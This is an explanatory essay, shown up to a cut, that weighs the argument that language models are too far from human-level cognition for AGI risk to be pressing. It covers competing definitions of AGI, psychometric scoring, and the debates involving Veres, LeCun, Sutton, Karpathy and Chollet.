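# How far language models are from human-level cognition, and whether the distance makes AGI risk remote

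## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across the whole range of cognitive work. The most capable AI systems of late 2026 are language models. These are neural networks, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. Developers train them first to predict text, then to follow instructions, reason and act through software tools. Some researchers worry that people could lose control of an AGI, or that a small group could use one to seize power. The argument from distance, a reply to this worry, is that current models are so far from human-level cognition that the risks of AGI are a remote concern.

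The argument is older than language models. An entry on AGI scepticism at the discussion site LessWrong collects early versions. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted that AGI would come "in the next couple of centuries". In 2012, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called AGI risk an "imprudent pastime" that drew attention from nearer threats. A 2009 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence took a milder view. It doubted that machines would escape control on a large scale, but still saw value in research on understanding and verifying complex systems. A more recent forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, argued that models had become only "somewhat better" in two years and would probably improve about as much in the next two, so there was no reason to expect AGI within five years.

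Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Human-level cognition requires certain abilities, such as learning lasting skills from experience. The evidence here comes from psychology, which has mapped the abilities people have, and from the study of whether a machine could do the same work by other means.
2. Current models lack some of these abilities. Tests of models bear on this, so long as a model cannot pass them by a workaround.
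3. Nothing in sight will supply the missing abilities soon. This is a prediction, and it rests on trends in test scores, the record of past breakthroughs and the judgment of forecasters.
4. Serious risk requires AGI. What matters here is the harm that less general systems can do, in hacking or biology for example.
5. Therefore serious risk is remote.

The conclusion that AGI risk is remote follows if "remote" means only "far in the future". Anyone who also claims that preparation can wait must show that preparing will take less time than the gap will take to close.

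### How developers make and use a language model

A developer starts with a network whose numbers, called weights, are random. During pretraining, the network predicts each next word fragment in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct fragments more probable. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, interviewed by Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), argues that this task is special because a network cannot predict text well without learning a good deal about the world.

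Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts many problems, a person or an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers have used this to produce models that write out their working at length before they answer, which lets them use more computation on harder questions.

After training, the developer freezes the weights, so using the model does not change them, however long a conversation lasts. The model's information about the current task is in its context window, the text it can take in at once. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes the result as a kind of amnesia, with every new session starting afresh. Henning similarly writes in *Continual Learning* that a trained model "learns" only from what somebody puts into its context or what a search system retrieves for it.

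Developers have built software to work around this limit. They give models tools, such as web browsers and programming environments, and files where a model can leave notes for later sessions. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing an action and looking at the result before choosing the next. Agents can also work in teams.

The statement that current models lack an ability can therefore refer to the frozen network or to the whole system around it, and the two can differ a lot in what they can do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments in which a system must work out the goal for itself. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it under the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. The weights were the same both times. The AGI Society also warns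 against combining the achievements of different systems as if they belonged to one. For example, a stronger, internal OpenAI model found the company's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Astra formalised and checked it.

### Three definitions of AGI

After Astra's release in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither gave a definition, as the AGI Society points out, and no test of AGI is generally accepted. Eddy Keming Chen and three other academics had argued earlier, in a *Nature* comment quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that generally intelligent systems already exist by reasonable standards. By that standard, the argument from distance fails. Its defenders have a more demanding standard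 in mind, and there are several candidates.

Open Philanthropy, a research funder, used an economic definition of AGI for an essay contest on AI risk. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. They said that the concept was hard to pin down and that their real interest was the existential threat. Another funder, the Future Fund, had used a similar definition less than six months earlier. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead and colleagues (2022) imagined a world in which some computer program could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, and they also counted any comparably profound transformation as AGI. Beckstead himself put the probability of AGI at 20% by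 2043 and 60% by 2100 at the time.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Leaving out physical work lowers the bar, but including every mainly non-physical occupation raises it, because falling short in just one is enough to postpone AGI. The choice of percentile also matters. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* describes a Google DeepMind scale on which a system that beats the median skilled person is a "competent" AGI and one that beats the 90th percentile is an "expert" AGI.

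The institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, with 2050 as the median year if that happens. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

A third approach defines AGI by cognitive ability, without reference to the economy. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory over decades by finding out which test scores rise and fall together. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 is an AGI.

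| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving novel problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
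| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invention | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, reasoning about and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability's points are split among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for understanding other people's mental states, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to feedback. GPT-5 missed two of the induction points and the one for adapting to feedback. Human graders use the best tests available at the time, so two graders can reach different totals.

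These scores are out of date, because GPT-5 is well behind the models of late 2026. The project's website still listed only the two original results in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the original table in November. The 57% figure is therefore not a current measure of the distance to AGI.

The total also depends on how one combines the scores. A plain sum lets strong mathematics make up for absent memory. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that a mind can be held back by its weakest part. Fourati instead uses the generalised mean, which raises each score to a power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p falls towards −1 (the harmonic mean), low scores reduce the result more. Averaging the results for p from −1 to 1 gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4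 7%. For p at or below zero, a single zero score should make the mean zero. At p = 0, Fourati avoids this only by replacing zeros with a tiny constant, so part of the 24% reflects that constant. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would still be an amnesiac, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

There are also doubts about the tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with fixing its list of abilities in advance, so that no developer can pass by choosing a favourable subset, but notes that it does not require skills to transfer to new conditions. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports that models ranked differently on human psychometric tests than on matched practical tasks. A high score would therefore be stronger evidence about a model's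 abilities than about the jobs it could do. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their measure does not directly predict automation.

Adam Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors, gives even odds of a score above 95% by the end of 2028 and 80% odds by the end of 2030, and has since said that newer models strengthened that confidence. The panel's date, 2050, is more than twenty years later. Some of that difference must come from who is forecasting, so it doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the definition. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gives a better measure. Its median date moved from 2047 to 2116 when the question changed from AI doing all tasks to AI fully automating all occupations, as Wesney (2026) notes in *Futures of Intelligence*.

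### One system under each definition

A system could have superb mathematics, good coding, poor long-term memory and no ability to run a robot. If we generously give it 2 of the 10 points for memory storage and full marks for the other nine abilities, its psychometric score is 92%. Mathematics adds at most ten points, however good it is. Coding adds nothing directly, because programming is not among the ten abilities, and the lack of robotics does not lower the score. By this measure AGI looks very close, although the harmonic mean of the same ten ability scores is only 71%.

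Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, a lack of robotics again does not disqualify a system, but the system has to code better than nine in ten professional programmers. Memory is probably the larger obstacle. Much of the value of a senior lawyer or manager comes from knowledge of particular cases and people accumulated over months, and the system would need notes and long contexts good enough to replace that knowledge.

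Robotics matters most under Open Philanthropy's definition, which does not exclude physical work. Nursing, building and farming are valuable tasks, and an AI that could not do them could hardly be said to do "nearly all" valuable tasks. Poor memory may matter less than one would expect, because the definition concerns what people can quickly and cheaply train an AI to do. A system that cannot learn on the job might still qualify if its developer could retrain it overnight for each new job.

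So the system is not an AGI on any of the three definitions, but it might still be dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues list types of AI that could arrive before AGI, including one that can run sophisticated cyber campaigns against critical infrastructure and one that does all of AI research without human input. If either came first, there would be serious risk before AGI.

### Gaps in degree and gaps in kind

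Developers can close a gap in degree by doing more of what they already do, with more computing power, more data and better-tuned training, but closing a gap in kind requires a different method. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, says some people expect a few more years of scaling to produce AGI, while others think it needs fundamentally new approaches. The argument from distance works only if at least one gap is in kind, or if a gap in degree is so wide that it would take decades to close at present rates of progress.

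Khoja and Hiscott use a finer scale. Some gaps need only business-as-usual engineering. Others need a "standard breakthrough", comparable to the first reasoning models in 2024, or a "paradigm shift" as large as the pretrained transformer, the network design behind language models. They put visual reasoning in the business-as-usual class because scores were already climbing. On part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. They thought lasting memory, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero, would need a standard breakthrough.

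A score stuck near zero is weak evidence of a gap in kind. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 on ARC-AGI-3, where Astra later reached 62.7%. Rising scores can also mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which one strength compensates for a missing ability, as when a model with no lasting memory relies on a very long context. They expect this to fail on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated experience, but if it succeeds, that work doesn't require the human form of memory.

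A gap in kind doesn't determine the date either. Khoja thinks that lasting memory needs a breakthrough but still gives even odds for 2028, because every leading laboratory is paying attention to the problem and ideas for solving it are already circulating. A sceptic who expects decades has to believe that the missing idea is a rarer, larger kind of breakthrough, or that several of these are missing.

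## Whether deep learning can reach only animal-like cognition

Sceptics who think AI differs in kind from human cognition often compare it with animals. Some think that deep learning (training neural networks with many layers, the method behind today's language models) can reproduce only the abilities people share with animals, such as perception, association and habit, and not symbolic or explanatory thought. Others think that language models, however well they write, do not yet understand the physical world even as well as an animal does.

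These two claims predict different failures. If the first is right, models should be good at recognising objects but bad at formal proofs and large programs, where a single misapplied rule can ruin the result. If the second is right, models should manage the proofs and programs but misread pictures, and robots that rely on them should struggle to load a dishwasher. So a success that counts against one claim may be what supporters of the other expected.

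Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and the best-known defender of the second claim, rejects the first. In 2022, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued that a network can learn to manipulate symbols from examples, without built-in rules. They also thought that most complex human abilities depend on imagining what would happen next rather than on symbols. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagrees and wants developers to combine deep learning with an explicit symbolic system.

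### The argument from Python

Csaba Veres, a language researcher, argued in detail for the first claim in several 2022 entries for the Future Fund's prize. He thought the probability of AGI by 2043 was close to zero.

The case depends on the idea of a classical symbol system, which combines discrete symbols by explicit rules. Logic is the standard example. From "A and B" one may infer A, whatever A stands for, because the A in the conclusion is the same symbol as the A in the premise. The programming language Python is another example, because its published grammar defines exactly which lines of code are legal. An "if" statement, for instance, has the word "if", an expression, a colon and a block of code, optionally followed by further branches.

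Veres set out the reasoning in *My argument against AGI*. Slightly condensed, it goes as follows.

1. Most theories of human reasoning, planning and language describe them as classical symbol processing.
2. Early AI researchers programmed such systems directly, and largely failed.
3. Deep learning then succeeded without explicit symbols. Some of its pioneers, such as Geoffrey Hinton, took this as proof that human intelligence is not symbolic either.
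4. But deep learning also writes correct Python. By the same reasoning Python would not be a symbolic system, and we know that it is one, because people designed it that way.
5. So a network's success at a task shows nothing about how people do the task.
6. So there is no scientific reason to expect deep learning to get closer to general intelligence than symbolic AI did.

Veres expected mimicry to achieve a lot where there are plenty of examples to copy, as with English and Python, but to fail at planning and creativity because they lack such examples.

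Steps 4 and 5 seem right. A network's ability to write fluent English does not refute the theory that people produce sentences from a grammar. Step 6 is much weaker. Most people who expect progress from deep learning do so because the systems keep improving, not because they think deep learning is the correct theory of the mind. Step 5 doesn't weaken the evidence of improvement. Losing one reason to expect success is also not in itself a reason to expect failure.

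Veres uses an example from Python to show what rules were supposed to add. In 2018, Python's developers proposed a new operator, written :=, that lets a program store a value in the middle of an "if" condition. A programmer can look up the grammar and see that := is legal there and a plain = is not. A network trained on older code has seen no examples of the operator, and one trained on students' code may have learned to use = by mistake. This was a fair criticism of a model that answers from its weights alone. However, coding agents can read the documentation, run the line and check the error message, which is roughly what a programmer does.

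Veres also relied on a distinction that the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince drew between two ways a network might reproduce the output of a rule-based system. It might contain parts that correspond to the rules, which would make it just another machine for running them, or it might get the same output by statistical means that correspond to no rule. Veres said that we would learn nothing new about the mind from the first kind of network, and that the second would only be mimicking. Both points are reasonable as psychology, but they work against Veres as a forecast of what networks can do. A network that has learned to run rules has the ability it was supposed to lack, and if a network gets the right output without rules, the output did not require them.

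A reader on the forum where Veres posted asked why the argument would not also apply to brains, which are masses of neurons with no visible symbols in them. Veres replied that people plainly do manipulate symbols, so brains must be able to, though nobody can yet say how. Veres also conceded that artificial networks can represent symbolic computations, and that some early ones did so by giving each variable its own unit. Veres's remaining claim was that the networks of 2022 were "nowhere near" doing this and that the leading researchers were not trying. That could have been true, but it is much narrower than the original claim.

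The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport gives a general reason to doubt arguments of this type. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) responds to a book by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue that AGI would require a software copy of the human neurocognitive system, that this system is complex in a technical sense, and that mathematics cannot predict such systems. Rapaport replies by distinguishing simulation from emulation. Suppose a function f describes what a person does, giving an output for each input. A machine *simulates* the person if it computes f by any method, and *emulates* the person if it computes f in the same way the person does, perhaps down to the same data structures. None of the common definitions of AGI requires emulation. Rapaport adds that Landgrebe and Smith rule out only the kinds of mathematical model known today,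 and that perfection is the wrong standard. A self-driving car, for example, has to be about as safe as an imperfect human driver.

### Naming what will be missing

Veres also gave the example of "The dog chased the cat but it got away", where "it" means the cat. If the sentence instead ends "but it tripped and fell", "it" more likely means the dog. Veres had found no language model that could reliably tell which animal "it" meant. A reader then tried each sentence five times on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and judged all ten answers correct.

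GPT-3 did worse on a statement of the form "if A and B, then A", where A was that the moon is made of green cheese and B was that cows chew cud. It kept denying that A followed, apparently because A is false. It accepted an inference of the same form about the invented words "blurbles" and "znurgs". When the reader asked it to reason step by step, it got the cheese version right a little less than half the time. People make a similar mistake, which psychologists call belief bias, when they judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. Since GPT-3 handled the invented words but often failed on the cheese version, it seems to have learned part of a rule, which is a problem for the view that networks either have rules or do not.

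Another reader asked Veres to stop using the word "intelligence" and instead name a capability that machines would need to take over or cause extinction, might well have in 500 years, and had no chance of having by 2043. Veres answered in general terms, citing planning and creativity, and then said that AI could already destroy us if somebody connected a deep-learning system to a nuclear arsenal. That claim contradicts a premise of the argument from distance, that serious risk requires AGI.

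Later in the exchange, Veres was more specific and named two abilities. The first was abduction, which means reasoning to the best explanation. For example, someone who sees a likeness of Winston Churchill in the sand concludes that a person drew it, although a wandering ant could in principle have left the same marks. The second was satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. Veres wrote that here deep learning "can't even ask the question".

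A later result weakens the satisfiability example. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reports that in October 2026 an internal Claude model found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that solves a standard form of this problem faster than a widely used hypothesis allowed. Abduction is harder to assess because there is no agreed test of it. But debugging is an everyday example, since a programmer has to work back from a symptom to its most likely cause, and coding agents do a great deal of it.

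### Explanation and creativity

Another argument for the first claim comes from the philosophy of science. Karl Popper held that people guess at theories rather than derive them from observations, then criticise the guesses and throw out the ones that fail. The physicist David Deutsch built on this view and describes people as universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood.

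Admirers of Popper and Deutsch usually think AGI is possible but far off. They think it is possible because, on Deutsch's principle, a universal computer can simulate any physical process, including the brain. They think it is far off because an AGI would have to create new explanations, and in their view no program yet does. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, found excellent chess moves, but people had given it the rules, and chess has a limited number of positions. Real problems have no such fixed limits, and new elements keep appearing. Human creativity also seems to have evolved only once, so it would be strange if it appeared just because networks got bigger. Deutsch's rule of thumb is that if you can't program something, you haven't understood it. Nobody understands creativity, so somebody has to work out a theory of it before anyone can program an AGI.

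The last point is the weak one, because it assumes that builders must understand an ability before a machine can have it. That was true of traditional software, but the developers of a neural network do not write the program it runs. Training produces that program through an enormous number of small corrections, and researchers often cannot explain the result. Human creativity also evolved without anyone understanding it. Popper's followers accept this, and even count genes as knowledge that nobody designed. They can reply that evolution took billions of years and produced such creativity only once. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects creativity to emerge from nothing, but training starts from a vast written record of people explaining things to each other.

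The comparison with board games is also somewhat weaker now, because mathematics has no fixed board. A model that proposes a proof, learns from a checking program that one step fails, and then repairs that step is following something close to Popper's cycle of guess and criticism. A defender of Popper can still object that people chose the problem and that few subjects have a checking program. Both points hold for most of the mathematical results of 2026. They leave open whether models can find good problems for themselves, but the original argument was that models could not create new knowledge at all.

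### How wide the gap between animals and people is

Calling a system "animal-like" is useful only if we know what animals lack. In their influential paper *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued, against Charles Darwin, that human minds differ from animal minds in kind and not only in degree. In their view, animals perceive relations between things but do not reason about relations between relations, or about the roles things play regardless of what those things look like.

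Experiments on "same" and "different" show what they meant. Psychologists trained pigeons to give one response to a display of 16 identical icons and another to a display of 16 different ones, and the pigeons transferred the skill to new icons. But when the experimenters showed fewer icons, the pigeons increasingly treated "different" displays as "same". Entropy, a simple measure of variety, predicts this. The entropy of a display is the sum of −p log₂ p over the types of icon, where p is the fraction of icons of each type. This is 0 bits for 16 identical icons and 4 bits for 16 different ones, but only 1 bit for two different icons. So the pigeons seem to have responded to how varied the display looked rather than to the abstract concept, whereas most people have no trouble seeing that two different icons are different.

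The journal published replies with the article. Gary Lupyan asked whether the gap comes from outside the mind, through the words and other symbols that people learn to use. Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie argued that words for relations help people think about relations, and that apes trained with symbols benefit too. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton defended the abilities of crows and jays. Penn and colleagues thought language and culture could not fully explain the difference.

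This dispute matters for language models because language is the only human trait they have. If Lupyan and Gentner are right, training on text should give a model much of the human ability for relational thought. On Penn and colleagues' view, a model might instead copy the products of relational thought without being capable of it.

Holyoak later helped to test this with Taylor Webb and Hongjing Lu. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), they reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most of a set of analogy problems, including a text version of the pattern puzzles used in intelligence tests. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell objected that the model's training data might have included similar problems. In 2024 they gave people and GPT models letter puzzles based on shuffled alphabets. People did about as well as they had with the ordinary alphabet,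 but the models did clearly worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the models did worse because they had trouble counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, and that GPT-4 solved the puzzles when it could write and run code.

So the models of 2023 had a less robust version of the ability than humans have, but one still far beyond the pigeons'. Analogy, handling hierarchical structure and reasoning about other people's beliefs are among the abilities that Penn and colleagues said animals lack. Language models do all three in text, often well, so their limitations are not the same as those of animals.

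### Cats and squirrels

Supporters of the second claim can accept all this. LeCun says that language models are good with sequences of symbols and that this is the easy part. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that, on stage in Paris in July 2026, he cited as evidence that there are no domestic robots or fully self-driving cars, and that no machine can do what a ten-year-old or even a house cat can. In Seoul on 12 October, he granted that language models excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but said that most information in the real world is much harder to predict. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

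LeCun has not softened his view of the future of these models. In a March interview quoted in Slashdot's *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion To Build AI*, he called the idea of extending them to human-level intelligence "complete nonsense". Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he also does not share the worry about AI risk.

LeCun has often supported this view in talks with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. Developers pretrain a large language model on roughly the same amount of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. The calculation shows that text is a narrow source of information. It is less clear that the child's cognition depends on receiving so many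 bytes, since most of them repeat what came a moment before, and people who are blind from birth grow up with normal intelligence.

The driving example has a similar problem. A teenager's few hours of practice come after sixteen years of looking at roads, moving about and guessing what other people will do. The fair comparison is with a pretrained model, which can also learn many new tasks from a few examples. LeCun could answer that nearly all of those tasks are in text, which is the limitation he is pointing out.

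LeCun instead proposes a world model, a system that learns mostly by watching and can then predict the consequences of an action. *AMI not AGI?*, a post at the linguistics blog Language Log, links the proposal to a design called JEPA, for joint embedding predictive architecture. One network turns a piece of video into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Another network takes the embedding of the visible part and predicts the embedding of a part that is hidden or still to come. Because the system doesn't have to predict individual pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. Designers do have to prevent it from giving every video the same embedding, which would make prediction trivial.

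Such a system can plan. A robot embeds a picture of the goal, uses the predictor to try out different sequences of actions, and chooses the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal. LeCun and colleagues at Meta tried this with V-JEPA 2 in 2025. They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of video from robots. Robot arms in two laboratories could then pick up and place objects, although the system had no training data from either laboratory. This is good evidence that the method works and needs little robot data, but these tasks are still much simpler than a cat's everyday behavior.

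The idea of a world model is itself unclear. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese survey of the field, reports Mitchell's complaint that the term has come to stand for everything current AI lacks, and that nobody knows how much of the world such a model should cover. Mitchell does agree that language models make many errors with maps and physical scenes. The survey also describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi journeys. The model gave sensible routes but did very badly when it had to take a detour, which a driver with a mental map would have managed easily.

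That experiment suggests that a network can predict a sequence well without an accurate model of what lies behind it. Other experiments suggest that learning to predict can produce such a model. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They found that it had formed an internal picture of the board, and when they altered the picture, the network's moves changed to match. The Othello result makes it hard to believe that a language model cannot have a world model in principle, but the taxi result is a good reason not to assume that it has one.

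Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the Turing Award, reaches a similar conclusion from a different argument. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that models must have learned how the world works in order to imitate so much text. Sutton disagreed, arguing that language models predict what a person would say, which is different from predicting what will happen. He added that they have no goal in the world and do not change when something unexpected happens, whereas an animal learns from the results of its actions all its life. Sutton considers language just "a small veneer on the surface", and said that "if we understood a squirrel", we would be "almost all the way there to understanding human intelligence".

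Patel had just pointed out that no animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors. He answered the remark about squirrels by citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that people survive by copying skills that no individual could work out alone, such as how to hunt seals in the Arctic. Sutton accepted the account but thought such copying was a small addition to trial and error. Penn and colleagues believe the opposite, that the step from squirrel to human is the large one. If Sutton is right that this step is small, the symbolic part of the mind is the easy part, and supporters of the first claim have misjudged the difficulty.

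Patel also asked about mathematics, since models had by then reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because working out the consequences of assumptions is a kind of computation, and a proof gives the system a goal, whereas the physical world has to be learned by experience. The proofs of 2026 therefore don't contradict his view. His claim that models have no goals is harder to defend, because developers now follow pretraining with a great deal of reinforcement learning, which rewards models for results, such as a program that passes its tests. His claim about surprise is still correct for the weights, which stay fixed in use, but not for the context, where a model that sees an error message will usually change course.

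### Animals and ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, rejects the comparison with animals. Karpathy points out in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that a squirrel does not learn from scratch. A zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth, which it could never do if it had to begin by twitching its muscles at random. Evolution has already given it most of the ability. Developers cannot rerun evolution, but they can train a network to imitate the documents on the internet. Karpathy calls this pretraining "our crappy evolution" because it also gives the network a good starting point for later learning.

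The result is a different type of mind, which Karpathy calls a ghost. It is a statistical distillation of what people have written. It might become more like an animal with further training, or it might become less like one. Karpathy says ghosts are to animals as planes are to birds.

Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy*, challenged the zebra argument on the grounds that a genome is too small to hold the strength of every connection in a brain. He put the human genome at three gigabytes, though at two bits for each of its roughly three billion base pairs it is closer to 0.75. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision. So evolution must pass on something more like a method of learning, while pretraining passes on knowledge. Karpathy agreed in part, but said that pretraining also builds circuits for learning and problem-solving. He suspected that the facts a network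 picks up in pretraining got in the way, and wanted researchers to find a way to remove them and keep what he called the cognitive core.

In *The space of minds*, Karpathy gives a reason to expect language models to have uneven abilities. Failing at almost any task can kill an animal, so evolution favours general competence. A language model faces no such threat if it fails to count the letters in "strawberry". Its training rewards it for imitating text, solving the problems in its training set and pleasing users, so it gets very good at those things but may be poor at similar tasks. On this account, there's no reason to expect a model to reach a cat's level before a mathematician's.

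Comparisons of brain size raise the same doubt. In 2024, LeCun estimated that a cat has about 800 million neurons with some 2,000 connections each, or 1.6 trillion connections in total. That is close to the number of parameters that people attributed to the largest language models of the time. LeCun concluded that the models must be missing something important, since they were the size of a cat's brain and could not do what a cat does. Another possible conclusion is that models are at about the level of a cat and need to grow a hundredfold to match a human brain, which has something like 100 trillion connections or more.

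Both conclusions treat a parameter as equivalent to a connection between neurons, which seems doubtful. Models with far fewer parameters than LeCun's cat has connections can write working programs, an ability cats lack entirely. Comparing computation gives a different answer again. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second, about what a single advanced AI chip can perform, are enough to match the human brain, given the right software. The estimate is very uncertain, but if it is even roughly correct, a shortage of hardware is not what keeps AI from behaving like a cat. These comparisons are poor evidence of how capable a model is, but somewhat better evidence of whether size is likely to be what models lack.

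### The evidence of 2026

The first claim has held up badly. Exact, rule-governed work, where its supporters expected mimicry to fail, is now among the things models do best. The Navier–Stokes proof is one example, since a checking program accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. Another is a large programming project that Jarred Sumner describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), in which Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Veres had quoted LeCun as admitting that the models of 2022 could not write long, complex Python programs because these require planning. Karpathy's view has also changed. In October 2025 he told Patel that agents could not yet do an employee's work and would need about a decade. By June 2026 he was writing that "working software increasingly comes out on a tap", in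 a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces.

Veres used the word "mimicry" to predict that models would fail at planning, but models that carry out an 11-day software project are planning in any sense that matters to an employer or to someone worried about cyberattacks. A defender could still call this mimicry with more examples to copy, but the word would then no longer predict what models can't do. Veres is still right that a network's success at language or mathematics doesn't show that human thought works without symbols. That conclusion is interesting for psychologists but has no bearing on when AGI will arrive.

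The first claim predicted that deep learning would succeed at perception, but perception is one of its weaker areas. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) reports that visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on a set of questions that people find easy. This is much closer to what LeCun and Mitchell would have expected. The lack of household robots also fits their expectations, but it doesn't only reflect limits in cognition, because a household robot also needs good hands, good batteries and a low price.

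The second claim therefore holds, but in a narrower form than its supporters usually give it. Current models understand the physical world much less well than they handle text, code and mathematics, and they do not keep learning from experience as a squirrel does. The broader statement that models are below the level of a cat assumes that cognition can be ranked on a single scale, with cats below mathematicians, and the evidence does not fit such a scale. LeCun's further claim, that language models can never acquire an understanding of the physical world, is still unsettled, since they now take in images and video as well as text and their scores on spatial tests have been rising.

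A weak grasp of the physical world matters most to the argument from distance if the definition of AGI includes physical work, as Open Philanthropy's does. It hardly matters for a system that writes software or looks for security flaws. The weakness also may not last for decades. LeCun's company AMI raised $1.03 billion to work on it, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), and AMI has competitors. If LeCun is right that world models are the missing piece, their success would bring human-level AI closer. A robot that could tidy a house it had never seen would be strong evidence that somebody had found the missing piece, whether it ran on a world model of LeCun's kind or on a descendant of today's language models.

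## Learning from few examples and after training

A robot tidying an unfamiliar house would have to work out quickly where things go, because nobody could have trained it on that house. Some researchers think general intelligence is this ability to learn a new skill from little data. On their view, a system could have thousands of skills and still not be general if each one took an enormous amount of data and the system could not add another by itself. Sutton's complaint that models, unlike squirrels, stop learning is partly about the same ability.

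### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, the engineer who created the Keras programming library, gave this idea its best-known form in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how different the tasks were from that experience. For a single task, a simplified version is:

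intelligence ∝ (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

The full measure averages this over many tasks. Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the experience does not supply. It is zero when the test repeats a practice problem, so a system gets no credit for a memorised answer.

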